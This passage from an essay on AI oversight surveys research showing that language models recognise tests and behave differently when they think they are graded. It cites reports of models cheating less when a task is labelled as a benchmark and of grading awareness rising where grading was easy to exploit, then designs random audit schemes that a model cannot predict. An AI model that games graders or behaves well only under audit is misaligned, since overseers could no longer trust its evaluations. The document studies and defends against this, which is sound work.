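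How often models mention being tested can also be a misleading measure of how often they recognize tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's results for two successive Claude models. When the institute asked after each interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Spontaneous mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. Low rates of such mentions are common. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), the rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models.

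Studies of models' internal activity give mixed results on whether models recognize tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use internal activity to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models examined, with an AUROC above 0.7. But this doesn't show that a model took a particular prompt for a test. To study that, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a symbol to its answer whenever it treated the prompt as a test, without mentioning the possibility of a test in its reasoning. None of the three types of tools they tried could reliably predict the symbol from the model's internal activity.

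The model's behavior varied greatly with the form of the question. With a system prompt that made the trained habit more prominent, the model added the symbol to 99.7% of answers on a well-known multiple-choice exam and to 14.8% of answers in real user conversations. The training examples encouraged some of that difference, but the original model's outputs had also often described exam questions as looking like test questions.

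Reasoning about tests can become more common during training that isn't meant to encourage it. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) followed OpenAI's o3 model through a stage of capabilities training that included no alignment tasks. The share of alignment tests that the model's output identified as alignment tests still rose from 2% to 20.6%. This kind of reasoning seems to be rare in real use. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, reviewers confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns.

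### Differences between types of task

The measurements closest to the problem of uneven audits compare different types of task. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude Mythos 5 had shown increasing signs during training of being aware that it was being graded. The signs increased mainly in coding environments where the company thought the grading was easy to exploit, and they were uncommon in the model's everyday work inside the company.

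Anthropic then suppressed the internal activity associated with awareness of grading. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls or to announce that it was following instructions, and it earned less reward. The changes were mostly in presentation, and the researchers saw no serious increase in misconduct. Rewriting the prompts to look more like real use reduced the same habits, even though awareness fell only modestly. Part of the difference between types of task therefore came from something other than awareness of grading, as one would expect if policies simply learn what earns reward in each setting.

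It is less clear whether recognising a test changes more serious behaviour. Anthropic described the behavioural effects in Claude Sonnet 5, another model from June 2026, as modest so far. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a large effect in a newer model, based on a small experiment that its author calls very tentative. Peralice took a task on which models often cheat and added a line identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1.

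Developers' own reports don't establish whether models can learn which items are likely to be audited. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's automated review linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. The company didn't report how large the changes in behaviour were or whether they were for the better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes reasoning about grading from undermining the result by acting on that reasoning, and lists awareness of tests among the limits of its alignment evidence.

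None of these findings means that a model could recognise a random audit. Test questions tend to differ from real use in their wording or set-up, but an item from a late draw is ordinary work. If every item has the same audit rate, even a model that recognised every benchmark perfectly would score 0.5, no better than chance, at guessing which items the computer will draw.

If audit rates differ between types of items, a model can partly predict which items will be audited. In the example with medical and everyday comparisons, 91% of the items drawn for audit are medical, so a model that knew only the two rates would score 0.86. It still couldn't tell which medical items an auditor would check, and 96% of them would go unchecked. But it could behave differently on the two types, and the evidence on test recognition suggests that models can make much finer distinctions.

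The findings are a more direct concern for audits that rely on specially written prompts, because a model may learn to recognise these prompts, much as raters can learn to recognise gold items.

### Designing audits before anyone has tested the risk

No published study appears to have tested whether a policy's errors concentrate in the kinds of preference comparison that auditors rarely check. The closest result from training is the slight clustering of answers just below a fixed audit threshold, which was weak evidence.

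An automatic trusted score would make a direct test practical. Researchers could correct many medical labels and few legal ones in some training runs, and do the reverse in others, so that a difference in difficulty between the subjects wouldn't distort the result. They would also need runs with the same number of corrections spread evenly, and runs with none. If models did worse on the subject with few corrections than models trained with no corrections, the uneven audits would have moved errors into that subject. If they did about the same, the audits would only have failed to help there.

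In the meantime, an easy precaution is to draw the items for audit at random after the rater submits the label, which a computer can do within moments. The draw then can't influence the answers or the labels, so *m*₀ and *m*₁ are equal on average and the bias disappears.

Every type of item also needs a minimum audit rate. If the developer in the example divided the 880 checks equally, the rates would be 2.2% for medical comparisons and 0.55% for everyday ones. The margin on the overall error rate would shrink from 5.7 to 2.4 points. The estimate for medical comparisons would be less precise, but 440 checks would still measure a 2% error rate there to within 1.3 points.

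A minimum rate protects only against neglect of the types that the developer has defined. Performance on everyday questions in one language might get worse while the everyday group as a whole looks stable. The developer can reduce this risk by regrouping the items, for example by subject one month and by language or length another.

The high rate can rotate as well. Suppose there are five groups of 20,000 comparisons a month, and each month the developer randomly picks a group that hasn't yet had its turn, then audits 4% of it and 0.1% of each of the others. This takes 880 checks a month, the same as before. After five months, each group has also had 880 checks, enough to measure an error rate near 10% to within 2 points if it has stayed steady. A group where errors are especially serious, such as medicine, should keep a high rate throughout. The drawback of rotation is that four of the five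 groups get only 20 checks each in any month, so a new problem in one of them could go unnoticed until its turn comes.
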